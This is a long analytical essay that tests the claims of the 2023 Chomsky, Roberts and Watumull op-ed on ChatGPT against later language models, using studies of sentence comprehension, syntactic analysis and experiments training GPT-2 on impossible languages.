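# Noam Chomsky's 2023 claims about ChatGPT, scored against later AI models

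## The 2023 op-ed, its claims and how they can be scored

*The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an op-ed by Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, appeared in the New York Times on 8 March 2023. It argues that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, only describe and predict, that they cannot explain anything, reason morally or tell the possible from the impossible, and that these defects are "ineradicable". Part of this is a forecast of what the programs would be able to do, which later models have tested. The rest is about how the programs work, and better performance may not bear on that at all, so the two parts have to be judged separately.

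The op-ed appeared fourteen weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had not expected much from the launch. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some staff bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. On 14 March 2023, six days after the op-ed, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Guzman (2023) covered the release for Fortune the same day in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*.

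### The authors

Chomsky, who was 94 at the time, is widely regarded as the founder of modern linguistics. Roberts, a professor of linguistics at Cambridge, studies how the grammars of the world's languages differ. The University of Cambridge's *Professor Ian Roberts* places that work within Chomsky's theory of an inborn capacity for language. Roberts has also directed a Cambridge project on the social effects of AI communications technology, according to *Ian Roberts*, a profile from CRASSH, the university's humanities research centre.

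The newspaper described Watumull only as a director of artificial intelligence at "a science and technology company". The company is Oceanit, of Honolulu, which announced the piece in *In Opinion NYTimes Chomsky Roberts Watumull The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023). Watumull is also Chomsky's co-author on a book, *Life, Information, Language, Intelligence*, according to the University of Hawaii at Manoa's *Jeffrey Watumull*. Oceanit has a stake in the question. In a later statement, *AI Safety*, the company presents its own "anthronoetic" (human-style) AI as the opposite of language models, which it calls "now and forever linguistically incompetent" and therefore dangerous. The statement doesn't show what Oceanit was building in March 2023. Readers would want to know about the company's interest, though it doesn't make the op-ed's argument wrong.

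Two months after the op-ed was published, the political economist C. J. Polychroniou asked Chomsky about it in *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For* (2023). Chomsky called Watumull "the actual author" and said that he and the other co-author were consultants who agreed with the article but did not write it. *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are 'marvels of machine learning'* (Bove, 2023), which appeared the same day as the op-ed, had attributed the text to Chomsky, repeatedly introducing quotations with "Chomsky wrote".

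The article's wording is Watumull's, but this makes only a small difference to judging the claims, because Chomsky endorsed the article and restated its central points in his own words in two interviews that spring. It matters where a verdict depends on exact wording, since Chomsky's own version is sometimes more careful.

Chomsky has given no later version of his claims to compare. He had a massive stroke in June 2023, and a year later he had difficulty speaking and the stroke still affected his right side (ABC News, *Linguist and activist Noam Chomsky hospitalized in his wife's native country of Brazil after stroke*, 2024). Reports of his death that month were false, his wife told the Associated Press (*Noam Chomsky's wife says reports of famed linguist's death are false*, carried by ABC News). In February 2026 she wrote that he was "completely unable to speak or engage in public discourse"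 (*Official Statement from Valeria Chomsky Regarding Jeffrey Epstein*). We therefore can't tell from his silence about newer models whether he still holds his 2023 views. He did give both of the spring interviews after GPT-4 was released, and its release did not change his view.

### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next piece of text (a word or part of one). In training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every piece that might follow. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After an enormous number of these steps, the network can write by picking a likely piece, adding it to the passage, and predicting again.

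For a text made of the pieces w₁, w₂, … wₙ, the model's probability for the whole is a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one piece given everything before it. Researchers can use the formula to measure how well a model predicts a given sentence or language, without asking the model any questions.

ChatGPT had further training on top of this. OpenAI (2022) said it started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers, and trained ChatGPT to give answers that scored highly. The op-ed's description of a "lumbering statistical engine" that extrapolates the most likely response fits the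 first stage better than the finished product, whose answers lean towards what the trainers preferred. But OpenAI conceded much of what the critics saw, warning in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible answers that were wrong or nonsensical, that slightly rewording a question could change the result, and that the last stage of training had no "source of truth" to check against.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by rewarding answers that pass a check, to write out long working before it answers. These models had become more common by 2026 and did better at mathematics, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an expert review.

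### The argument

Chomsky and colleagues begin by contrasting how ChatGPT and a young child learn. The program finds correlations in hundreds of terabytes of data, while the child hears far less and learns a grammar, a system of rules that can produce sentences nobody has said before. The authors think the child can do this because much of the system is there at birth.

In Chomsky and Mirfakhraie's interview *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (2023), Chomsky lists three things that shape the growth of language in a child: innate structure, outside stimuli and laws of nature. Universal grammar is strictly the theory of the innate structure, although people often use the term for the structure itself, as the op-ed does. The structure is supposed to help children acquire language and also limit which languages they can acquire. Linguists can invent an "impossible" language, such as one that negates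 a sentence by always putting "not" after the third word. The rule is simple to state, but on Chomsky's account a child could not acquire it in the normal way, because human grammars work on phrases and do not count words.

Chomsky and his co-authors argue that machine learning is limited to description and prediction, and cannot explain. Someone who drops an apple can describe what happened ("the apple falls") or predict it ("the apple will fall if I open my hand"). An explanation adds a cause and a counterfactual, which is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. In this case, the apple would not have fallen without gravity. In their view, a program that predicts the motion of bodies without using Newton's laws has not done science, even if every prediction is correct.

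They then join the two lines of thought. People can entertain only some possibilities when they learn or think, and criticism narrows these further. ChatGPT and similar programs, they say, are "unlimited in what they can 'learn'" and so cannot tell the possible from the impossible. Such programs will learn an impossible language as readily as English, and accept a flat earth as readily as a round one. On this view, a learner that rules nothing out in advance has no basis for explaining why the world is one way and not another.

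That last step needs more support, because being able to represent a false theory is different from being unable to reject it when the evidence comes in. Many people have also learned that the earth is flat, and many others that it is round. The best defense of the op-ed is probably that humans reject a false theory by reasoning about what could be so, whereas a program only shifts its probabilities, but that argument needs a way to tell the two activities apart.

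The authors make a similar argument about morality. Moral thinking, they say, means constraining a free imagination with principles about what ought to be. They recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced racist and misogynistic posts in 2016 after users fed it such material. They think OpenAI avoided a repeat only through crude restrictions that left ChatGPT with nothing to say on controversial questions, and they illustrate this with a long exchange between Watumull and ChatGPT about the ethics of terraforming Mars. They conclude that these systems must either overgenerate, producing both truth and falsehood, or undergenerate, committing to nothing.

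Chomsky later told Mirfakhraie that the need for huge amounts of data was the "minor" flaw in treating language models as an account of human language, and that the major one was that they "do just as well with impossible languages". In the conversation with Polychroniou, he gave the same point as his reason for thinking that no improvement in this kind of AI could help. The most philosophical-sounding part of his case therefore depends on a factual premise, which can be tested by training a model on an impossible language.

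### The claims

Six claims in the op-ed are definite enough to examine.

| Claim | Words in the op-ed | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Models will misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | "may well predict, incorrectly" | Forecast, hedged |
| Models learn possible and impossible languages equally well | "with equal facility" | Claim of principle, with a measurable consequence |
| Machine learning contains no causes or laws | "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws" | Claim of principle |
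| Its predictions are poor and will stay so | "will always be superficial and dubious" | Forecast with no end date, derived from principle |
| ChatGPT cannot reason morally | "absence of a capacity to reason from moral principles" | Claim of principle |
| Developers will not get the balance between creativity and constraint right | "will continue to struggle" | Forecast |

"John is too stubborn to talk to" means that John is so stubborn that nobody can reason with him. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that a program may well take it to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to other people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. They print a long conversation with ChatGPT about Mars but don't report testing it on this sentence. Their prediction is therefore a guess from theory, but a useful one, because anyone with a chatbot could check it.

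"Struggle" is harder to interpret, because the forecast would be true whether developers eventually succeeded or failed. It is informative only if it means they will fail. The authors' conclusion supports that reading, since they call these programs "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint".

The op-ed also includes a general hedge, that real understanding in machines "may come", but not "if machine learning programs like ChatGPT continue to dominate the field". I doubt this allows a defender to dismiss every later success on the grounds that a reasoning model is no longer a program "like ChatGPT". The hedge covers the arrival of machine understanding, not the defects in the table. The op-ed also names machine learning as its target in the first paragraph, and reasoning models are products of machine learning, built on the same next-word predictors. A system that worked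 from hand-written principles of grammar or physics would be a real exception, but the leading models of 2026 don't work that way, so the condition has been met and the forecasts can be judged.

### Competence, performance and two readings

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition separate competence, the system of knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker does with it. Chomsky traces the distinction to Aristotle. For example, a speaker's competence includes a grammar that allows sentences of any length, but memory and patience limit performance, so speakers don't produce sentences of ten thousand words.

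Chomsky relies on this distinction throughout his answers to Polychroniou. Asked whether programs could surpass human capabilities, he said "definitely yes" if the word means performance, and added that some, such as the calculator in a laptop, had done so for a long time. On competence, he said that chatbots "cannot in principle" match humans at language. He compared people who think chatbots refute linguistics to someone who tells students of insect navigation that their problem is solved because airline pilots can find their way, although the pilots' success does not explain how insects navigate.

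Each claim in the op-ed can be read as predicting that models will fail at some task (the performance reading) or as saying that their design cannot amount to understanding, however well they perform (the in-principle reading). The in-principle reading is easier to defend, and fairness to the authors requires taking it seriously. But it can't replace the performance reading everywhere, because the op-ed also makes an explicit claim about performance when it says that the differences between programs and minds put "significant limitations on what these programs can do".

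Chomsky's in-principle position also contains two separate claims. The first is that the models lack anything like a speaker's knowledge of language, and the second is that studying them teaches us nothing about human language. In the May interview he moves from the first to the second within a few lines, supporting a claim about what chatbots can match with a standard for theories of language. The second claim could be true even if the first is false. For example, a model might contain an excellent grammar of English but have learned it in a way no child could.

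He also told Polychroniou that more data and larger models would improve the imitation of human behaviour "while revealing more clearly the failure in principle". On that view, better performance can never count against him, though other evidence can, such as how fast models learn different languages or what researchers find when they look inside them.

### Four verdicts

Each claim, on a given reading, can get one of four verdicts. It is *borne out* if the evidence agrees with it and *refuted* if the evidence contradicts it. It is *contested* if informed researchers still disagree about the evidence or what it shows. It is *not testable as stated* if no result could count against it as worded in the op-ed.

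Later models count as evidence because Chomsky and his co-authors called the defects ineradicable. A claim that was true of the ChatGPT of March 2023 therefore still fails if it is false of later models. A claim that uses "always" or "cannot" is easy to refute, since one clear, repeatable exception is enough. Testing the claim of "equal facility" requires a measurement and a judgement about how large a difference matters.

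The score for the forecast that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious" depends on how it is read. As a claim about performance, it means that the predictions will be unreliable. Chomsky himself gave a counterexample in May 2023, when he credited computing with helping scientists on protein folding, a problem he called "critical and recalcitrant". He described the technology as massive and rapid search and named no system. The best-known one is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network that learned from known protein structures to predict the shapes of others. It isn't a chatbot, but the forecast covers machine learning systems in general. AlphaFold was in use well before the op-ed appeared, so on the performance reading the forecast was already false when it was published.

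On the in-principle reading, a prediction without an explanation is superficial even if it is correct. Chomsky and colleagues write that prediction of this kind, "even when successful, is pseudoscience". AlphaFold's predictions could be right for every protein in nature and still be superficial in this sense. The verdict on this reading is therefore *not testable as stated*. Testing it would require specifying what observable behavior shows that a system has an explanation. In the apple example, as a start, a system that has the explanation should be able to say what would have happened without gravity, and should be right in cases it has not met before.

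## Interpreting English sentences and explaining their grammar

The op-ed's forecast about "John is too stubborn to talk to" depends on how that sentence differs from "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill". In the longer sentence, John is so stubborn that he won't talk to Bill. Removing "Bill" changes the meaning, so that John is too stubborn for other people to talk to him.

Linguists explain the change with two silent parts of the sentence. "Talk to" needs an object, and in the shorter sentence, without "Bill", readers understand the object to be John. "Talk" also needs a subject, which neither sentence states. Readers take it to be John in the longer sentence and people in general in the shorter one.

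Linguists call the silent object a gap, and the phrase that gives it its meaning a filler. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) discusses a closely related sentence, "These snacks are tough to buy here", where the gap comes after "buy" and "these snacks" is the filler. Grammar restricts where a gap can appear. "These snacks are tough to buy the bag that carried here" is ungrammatical, although a patient reader can guess what it would mean.

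Chomsky and colleagues expected the analogy with "John ate" to mislead a program. "John ate" means that John ate something unspecified, but in "John is too stubborn to talk to", the person not being talked to is John. Dropping "Bill" from "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" looks just like dropping "an apple" from "John ate an apple", so a learner that only compared strings of words could easily miss the difference.

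Chomsky and his co-authors say programs may misread the sentence because they "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". But people can understand a sentence without being able to explain its grammar. Nearly every adult speaker of English reads this one correctly, and very few could state the rule. The op-ed draws much the same distinction earlier, when it contrasts the grammar a child builds unconsciously with the explicit version that linguists work out "laboriously". Perhaps Chomsky and his co-authors meant that the programs lack even the unconscious kind. In that case, a program that reliably reads such sentences correctly is evidence against their claim, whether or not it can explain the grammar.

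### A test on the day of publication

On 8 March 2023 a commenter called justkevin asked ChatGPT what "John is too stubborn to talk to" means. ChatGPT correctly answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, and that it is "difficult or impossible to communicate with John because of his stubbornness". Justkevin posted the exchange in *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter about the op-ed.

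Justkevin did not conclude that ChatGPT understands language as people do. In the same comment, justkevin imagined aliens whose conversations happen to follow the rules of the board game Go. The aliens might meet a Go champion and wrongly decide that he understood their language as they did.

One prompt is weak evidence in any case. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who defends Chomsky's overall view, thought the op-ed's own examples were too anecdotal. He wrote in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky* that ChatGPT is so erratic that "single examples prove little". This applies to its successes as much as its failures. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The sentence is also an old textbook example, so ChatGPT's training data may have included the correct reading with an explanation.

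A proper test would use many new sentences of the same form. Researchers might ask a model who is interviewing whom in "The minister is too shy to interview" and in "The minister is too shy to interview the candidates", repeating each question several times. Nobody appears to have published a test exactly like this, so the evidence has to come from studies of related structures and of other sentences that are easy to misread because of their surface form.

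### Reading sentences

The early results were poor. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) gave seven models and 400 people short texts made of common words, each followed by a question. One text was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, which she did. As a group, the models did no better than chance. Google's Bard fell below chance, two other models reached 66%, and GPT-4 reached 83%. People were mostly right, and 51 of them made no mistakes.

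The researchers also asked every question three times. Bard gave the same answer all three times on only 66% of the questions, and Falcon, the most consistent model, did so on 83%. People almost never changed their answers. A model this inconsistent could pass the op-ed's test on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Dentella and colleagues suggested that the models lack an operation for combining words into structured meanings. But all seven models learned by predicting text, so a flaw in that method can't by itself explain why GPT-4 did so much better than Bard.

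Later studies used sentences that people also find hard, such as garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong analysis at first. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people first read "the deer" as the object of "hunted", then find that it must be the subject of "ran". That leaves "hunted" without an object, like "ate" in "John ate". The mistake resembles the one in the op-ed's forecast, because readers rely on which words are next to each other and misjudge who did what to whom.

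Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and models questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" People got 37.0% right, compared with 95.4% on easy questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did best among the models, averaging 78%. Many models struggled where people did. Both did worse when the noun was a likely object of the verb, as in "hunted the deer" rather than "hunted the child". The mistake also appeared without a leading question. Given "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 drew a boy washing a dog.

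People saw the sentence one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds per word, and then had five seconds to answer, while the models had the whole sentence available. The low human score therefore reflects performance under time pressure and is weak evidence of what English speakers know. The scoring is also debatable. Amouyal and colleagues counted "no" as the right answer about the deer, but acknowledged that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", since a man who is out hunting when a deer runs off may well have been hunting that deer.

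*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) widened the comparison to seven difficult structures and 31 models. People averaged 28.3%. OpenAI's o3, a later reasoning model, averaged 74.5% when set to think briefly and about eight points more when set to think at length. Thinking time mattered most for GPT-5, which scored 46.8% on garden-path sentences at low effort and 88.9% across all seven structures with more thinking.

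Each difficult sentence in this study had a plain counterpart. People and most of the models did worse on the difficult version. The weakest models did badly on both versions, while the strongest did equally well on both and so did not show the human pattern of difficulty.

One of the seven structures uses "too … to", like the op-ed's sentence. People almost always take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that we shouldn't ignore any head injury, however trivial. Its literal meaning is the opposite, that we can ignore them all. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) lists what a reader needs to interpret the sentence, including the ability to process several negations at once and knowledge of how the world works. It predicted that language models would struggle because earlier ones were bad at negation.

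People got 28% of these questions right, while GPT-5 got 83% right even at low effort. Both common sense and the usual use of such phrases favour the wrong reading, so the machine the op-ed describes, which extrapolates the most probable answer, should get these questions wrong too.

The best support for the op-ed's forecast comes from tests of small models on sentences that leave a verb's subject unstated. The person who is to leave is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" but John in "John promised Mary to leave". A reader who always picks the nearest noun will get "told" right and "promised" wrong. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested seven small, publicly downloadable models on 48 purpose-written sentences of these two types in English, Chinese and German.

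The largest of the seven, Qwen3-14B, chose the correct paraphrase for 23 of the 24 sentences of the "told" type but only 14 of the 24 of the "promised" type, where guessing would get 12. A much smaller version got only a quarter of the "promised" type right, which means it usually chose the nearest noun. Chomsky and his co-authors had this kind of error in mind, and these models were released two years after they wrote.

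Lu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to work out who was supposed to leave, using a model's internal activity but not its answer. For Qwen3-14B, the classifier was right on every sentence. The information was in the network but did not reach the output. In Chomsky's terms, that looks more like a failure of performance than of competence, the reverse of what he says about chatbots.

The result is only suggestive. A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, and Lu and colleagues reported the score from the network's best-performing layer, which makes the result look stronger. More direct evidence about silent objects comes from experiments that change a network's internal activity and test whether its predictions change accordingly. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) reports from such experiments that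 models handle different English sentences with gaps through partly shared mechanisms. There would be no particular reason to expect this of a learner that only matched word patterns, because the sentences look quite different on the surface.

On the performance reading, the forecast that these programs will misread sentences like the op-ed's is *refuted*. The op-ed hedged with "may well", and the exact structure still lacks a controlled test. But the op-ed presented the misreading as a consequence of how machine learning works, and the strongest models now correctly read sentences that mislead most people. The in-principle reading, that models get the right answer without anything like a speaker's grammar, is *contested*. The work on internal activity suggests that models have some grammatical structure, but does not settle how closely it resembles a speaker's grammar.

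### Explaining the rules

In 2023 chatbots were better at defining grammatical terms than at applying them. *Can Chat GPT solve a Linguistics Exam?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT defined the technical terms correctly but had trouble finding the phrases in a given text. It once suggested that "she" could replace an entire sentence, a mistake people would be unlikely to make.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) gives another case. Chomsky devised "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in the 1950s to show that a sentence can be perfectly grammatical and still make no sense. ChatGPT could explain the point but didn't apply it in its own examples, which included "blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly". Blue, glittery unicorns are unusual, but they involve no contradiction, unlike things that are both colorless and green. All of ChatGPT's examples also exactly copied the original's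 pattern of two adjectives, a noun, a verb and an adverb.

Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) wrote 90 new sentences and 30 sets of invented words for *Large linguistic models*, so that AI models could not recite answers from a textbook. The latest version of the study, from 2025, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-preview on this material. Three graduate students in linguistics marked every answer right or wrong, and the majority decided.

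Most of the work consisted of drawing syntactic trees, the diagrams in which linguists show how words group into phrases and phrases into sentences. There were four tasks:

- **Ambiguity.** "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted a woman expelled, or that she wanted somebody's plaster cast removed. The model had to draw a tree for each meaning.
- **Recursion**, which means placing a phrase inside another of the same type. One item was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". The model had to draw the tree and then add a further layer.
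- **Movement.** In "When do you think she will arrive?", "when" stands at the front but belongs with "arrive". The model had to mark the place it came from. Some of the 30 sentences were of the same type as "These snacks are tough to buy here", which makes this task the nearest to the op-ed's silent object.
- **Invented phonologies.** The model saw 40 words of a made-up language and had to state the rule behind their sounds. In one of these languages, consonants such as f and s doubled whenever they came between two vowels.

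| Task | o1-preview | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Trees for an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Tree for a recursive sentence | 87% | about 36% |
| Tree showing movement | 93% | 20% to 27% |
| Where an invented sound rule applies | 63% | below 14% |

All four models were nearly always right about whether a sentence was ambiguous or recursive, and in the sound problems the older ones could often say which sound changed into which. The older models had trouble when they had to work out a sentence's structure or the conditions under which a rule applied. Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1-preview did better because it writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, much as a linguist would.

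GPT-3.5 Turbo is the closest of the four to the ChatGPT of March 2023, and it got only 20% of the movement trees right. The op-ed's claim that such programs could not explain English syntax was therefore roughly accurate when it appeared. But ChatGPT could interpret the op-ed's sentence correctly. If the answer on MetaFilter was typical, the op-ed's "because" was wrong, since the program, like people, did not need to explain the rule to follow it.

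Drawing a correct tree is also a limited form of explanation. The prompts specified which theory to use, and linguists had developed that theory over decades. Applying it correctly doesn't explain why English has these rules and not others, which is what Chomsky and his co-authors want from a linguist. Beguš and colleagues leave open whether models can devise analyses that no linguist has proposed. The tests with invented languages come closer to that, because the model had to find the rule itself.

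*Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) directly disputes the more favourable findings of Beguš and colleagues. Five of its six authors had also worked on the study by Dentella and colleagues. The team gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model set to its highest effort, and repeated each prompt three times. They found that the model could not reliably separate a sentence's structure from its meaning.

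Some of the failures are hard to excuse. When asked for an unmistakably ungrammatical sentence, the model wrote one that was surreal but grammatical. When asked to break a grammatical rule of its choice, it offered "Who did who see?", which is a normal question for someone who has missed part of a story. Murphy and colleagues point out that a person could simply list random words. The model also had to sort sentences into four grades of acceptability, and it put only one of ten borderline sentences in the borderline grade.

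Other items are weaker evidence about the model. It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense because it gives no second number to compare with the number of athletes. Many people also accept such sentences at first, which is why linguists call them illusions. The model also accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb, although Dentella and colleagues had noted that readers may miss the same omission in a nearly identical sentence. In a set of 16 sentences, the model caught all 11 ungrammatical ones but wrongly rejected three of the five grammatical ones. One of those was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which Murphy and colleagues count as grammatical because Saul might be a prize, perhaps a pet, though many native speakers would reject it too.

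Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they used few sentences and had no human scores for comparison. Without those scores, the results can show that o3-mini-high makes mistakes, but not that it makes more than people do. They also treat this model as the best that OpenAI could offer, which is odd because OpenAI had presented it as an advance in what small models can do.

The item that drew the most direct reply is based on the sentence "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical if "dog" is also a verb meaning "follow". It then means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Murphy and colleagues replaced "dog" with an invented word, "glart", defined as both a kind of alien and the action of pleasing. They added an extra "glarts" at the end and asked the model whether the result was grammatical. The model's answer was yes, but by their analysis the sentence is ungrammatical.

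Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, responded that they were not sure how to answer this, "even as professional linguists". The prompt does not say whether "glart" takes an object, or whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. When they tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model from Anthropic, it gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues wanted. It added that the answer might differ if "glart" reversed the subject and object of "please", a doubt that Futrell and Mahowald share. This is again a single prompt, and the string of words they print is one word shorter than the original. They say that they do not generally endorse testing models this way, and admit that they picked one of the stranger items.

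Futrell and Mahowald's more useful point is that a model can know a grammar without being good at questions about grammar. Many fluent speakers would struggle with the "glart" question, and a model may use quite different internal processes to analyse a sentence than to write one. Even if the failures Murphy and colleagues found persisted in the newest models, they would mostly show that the models were bad at analysing grammar, and would leave open how well they had learned English. Futrell and Mahowald also concede that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly, and that linguistic theory still explains human language better than the models do.

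The claim that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax" is *refuted* as a statement about performance. It was close to the truth for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but o1-preview correctly analysed 28 of 30 new sentences with movement. The failures of o3-mini-high show that a reasoning model can still be unreliable at grammar, which is a weaker criticism than saying it cannot explain the rules. As a statement about what these programs can do in principle, the claim is *contested*. A defender of the op-ed can say that the models apply explanations which linguists found, and this is fair for the syntactic trees. The argument is harder to make for the invented languages, because no linguist had analysed them and o1-preview still worked out where the rule applied in 19 of 30 cases.

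## Learning possible and impossible languages

Moments after Gary Marcus posted his defence of the op-ed, Chomsky emailed him, and Marcus added part of the message to the post. Chomsky compared language models to a physical theory that describes both what happens and what can't happen without distinguishing them, and so adds nothing to physics. He wrote that the models work "as well, or badly" for languages that people cannot acquire as for those they can. He called the flaw "irremediable", because whatever improves the models on real languages will also improve them on impossible ones.

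If Chomsky is right, a chatbot's fluent English is no evidence that it has anything like a speaker's knowledge, because the same program could have become just as fluent in a language no child could learn. He loses his main reason for saying that improvement can't help if impossible languages are harder for models to learn than possible ones. His email also implies that models should get better at impossible languages as they get better at English, which can be tested on later models.

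The op-ed linked its claim to a single experiment, as Bowers and Mitchell point out in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). They had run that experiment themselves and reported it in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020). They trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. (ChatGPT is a transformer, a later design that can consult all the earlier words directly.) The training text was about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, which they altered in three ways. At a random point in each sentence, they either reversed the remaining words, inserted one word 23 times before the sentence continued, or replaced every remaining word with another using a fixed scrambled dictionary.

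They then tested whether the network correctly predicted a singular or plural verb after a given subject. It was right 79.3% of the time in both ordinary English and the reversed version, compared with 73.2% with the repeated word and 75.6% with the scrambled dictionary. None of the differences was statistically significant.

That is modest support for a claim about all such programs. The test covered one point of grammar and came after training had finished, so it shows little about how easily the network learned each version. It could also have missed a real drop, because there were only a handful of training runs. The score for the repeated word was six points below the score for ordinary English, with a standard error of 4.6 points.

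### Measuring how easily a model learns a language

Most later studies use the same method. Researchers use a rule to alter every sentence in a body of English text, then train a model on the result. The model's adjustable numbers start at random, so it contains no information about English before training. The researchers train a second model of the same design on the unaltered text. At intervals during training, they test how well each model predicts new sentences in its own language. If one model lags behind, its language is harder for that design to learn.

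The usual measure is perplexity. For a sentence of n words,

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. Suppose a model reads "The dog barked loudly" and gives "The" a probability of 1/5, "dog" 1/50, "barked" 1/10 and "loudly" 1/4, each time taking the earlier words into account. The product is 1/10,000. With four words, the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. A model that was certain of every word, and right, would score 1.

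Now suppose another model has learned reversed English and reads "loudly barked dog The". If it gives the words probabilities of 1/100, 1/40, 1/10 and 1/4, the product is 1/160,000 and the perplexity is 20. A perfect predictor would have the same overall perplexity on both languages, because every English sentence has exactly one reversed counterpart, which is equally common. Any gap between the two models must therefore come from how they learn. Researchers call a learner's built-in tendency to pick up some patterns more easily than others its inductive bias.

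The same reasoning applies to any rule that a reader could undo. It doesn't apply to a random shuffle, where word order is noise and even a perfect predictor would do worse. High perplexity on randomly shuffled text is therefore poor evidence against Chomsky, although several studies include it.

### GPT-2 and altered English

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) used this method to test the op-ed's claim. They trained GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, on versions of BabyLM. BabyLM is a collection of about 100 million words meant to approximate what an English-speaking child might encounter. For each language, they trained five models from different random starting points and measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences.

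Their rules apply to the pieces that GPT-2 splits text into. For example, it splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf". This splitting explains some of the odd results below.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| None | He cleans his very messy bookshelf. |
| Random shuffle | cleans He messy books he lf very . his |
| Full reversal | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Verb marker four words late | He clean his very messy bookshelf S. |

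In the last language, verbs lose their endings, and a separate marker shows whether the verb is singular (S) or plural (P). The comparison language puts the marker straight after the verb, like the English ending, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf." The last language puts it four words later, so a learner has to count. Both the reversed language and the English that Kallini and colleagues compared it with have a marker at a random point in each sentence.

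The random shuffle had the highest perplexity. Three fixed shuffles, which reorder all sentences of the same length in the same arbitrary way, came next. Shuffles within small windows had lower perplexity, and the smaller the window, the lower it was. A window of three pieces came close to ordinary English, as did a language that puts every second piece first and the rest after. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training.

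For the reversed and counting languages, which are nearer to what linguists usually mean by impossible, the gaps were much smaller. Kallini and colleagues call the differences between the marker languages "quite minimal". They therefore looked at those languages more closely, using surprisal, which measures how unexpected a single word is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The models predicted the marker best when it came straight after the verb. In that language, leaving the marker out also caused the largest rise in surprisal at the word that appeared in its place. GPT-2 found it easier to count four word pieces than four whole words, presumably because it processes text in pieces. People don't use these units, so they would probably find a different order of difficulty among the counting rules.

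*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) describes an objection by the linguist Tim Hunter. The natural marker is next to its verb, while the impossible ones are some distance away, so GPT-2 may have had trouble with the distance and not with the counting. A fairer comparison would use a marker that is equally far from the verb but whose position depends on phrases, such as one that always follows the verb's object. The experiment can't establish whether GPT-2 would treat the two markers alike, and Hunter's argument doesn't show that it would.

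In the last of the three experiments, Kallini and colleagues examined the networks' internal activity. They ran a model on the beginning of a sentence with a singular subject, then again with the subject made plural. They copied the internal activity at one position from the second run into the first and checked whether the model now predicted the plural marker. By repeating this at every layer and position, they could trace where the network kept the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. In all three marker languages, this information stayed at the subject for roughly the first three layers and then moved to the position just before the marker. The model trained on the natural rule developed this pattern sooner, after about 1,500 of the 3,000 training steps.

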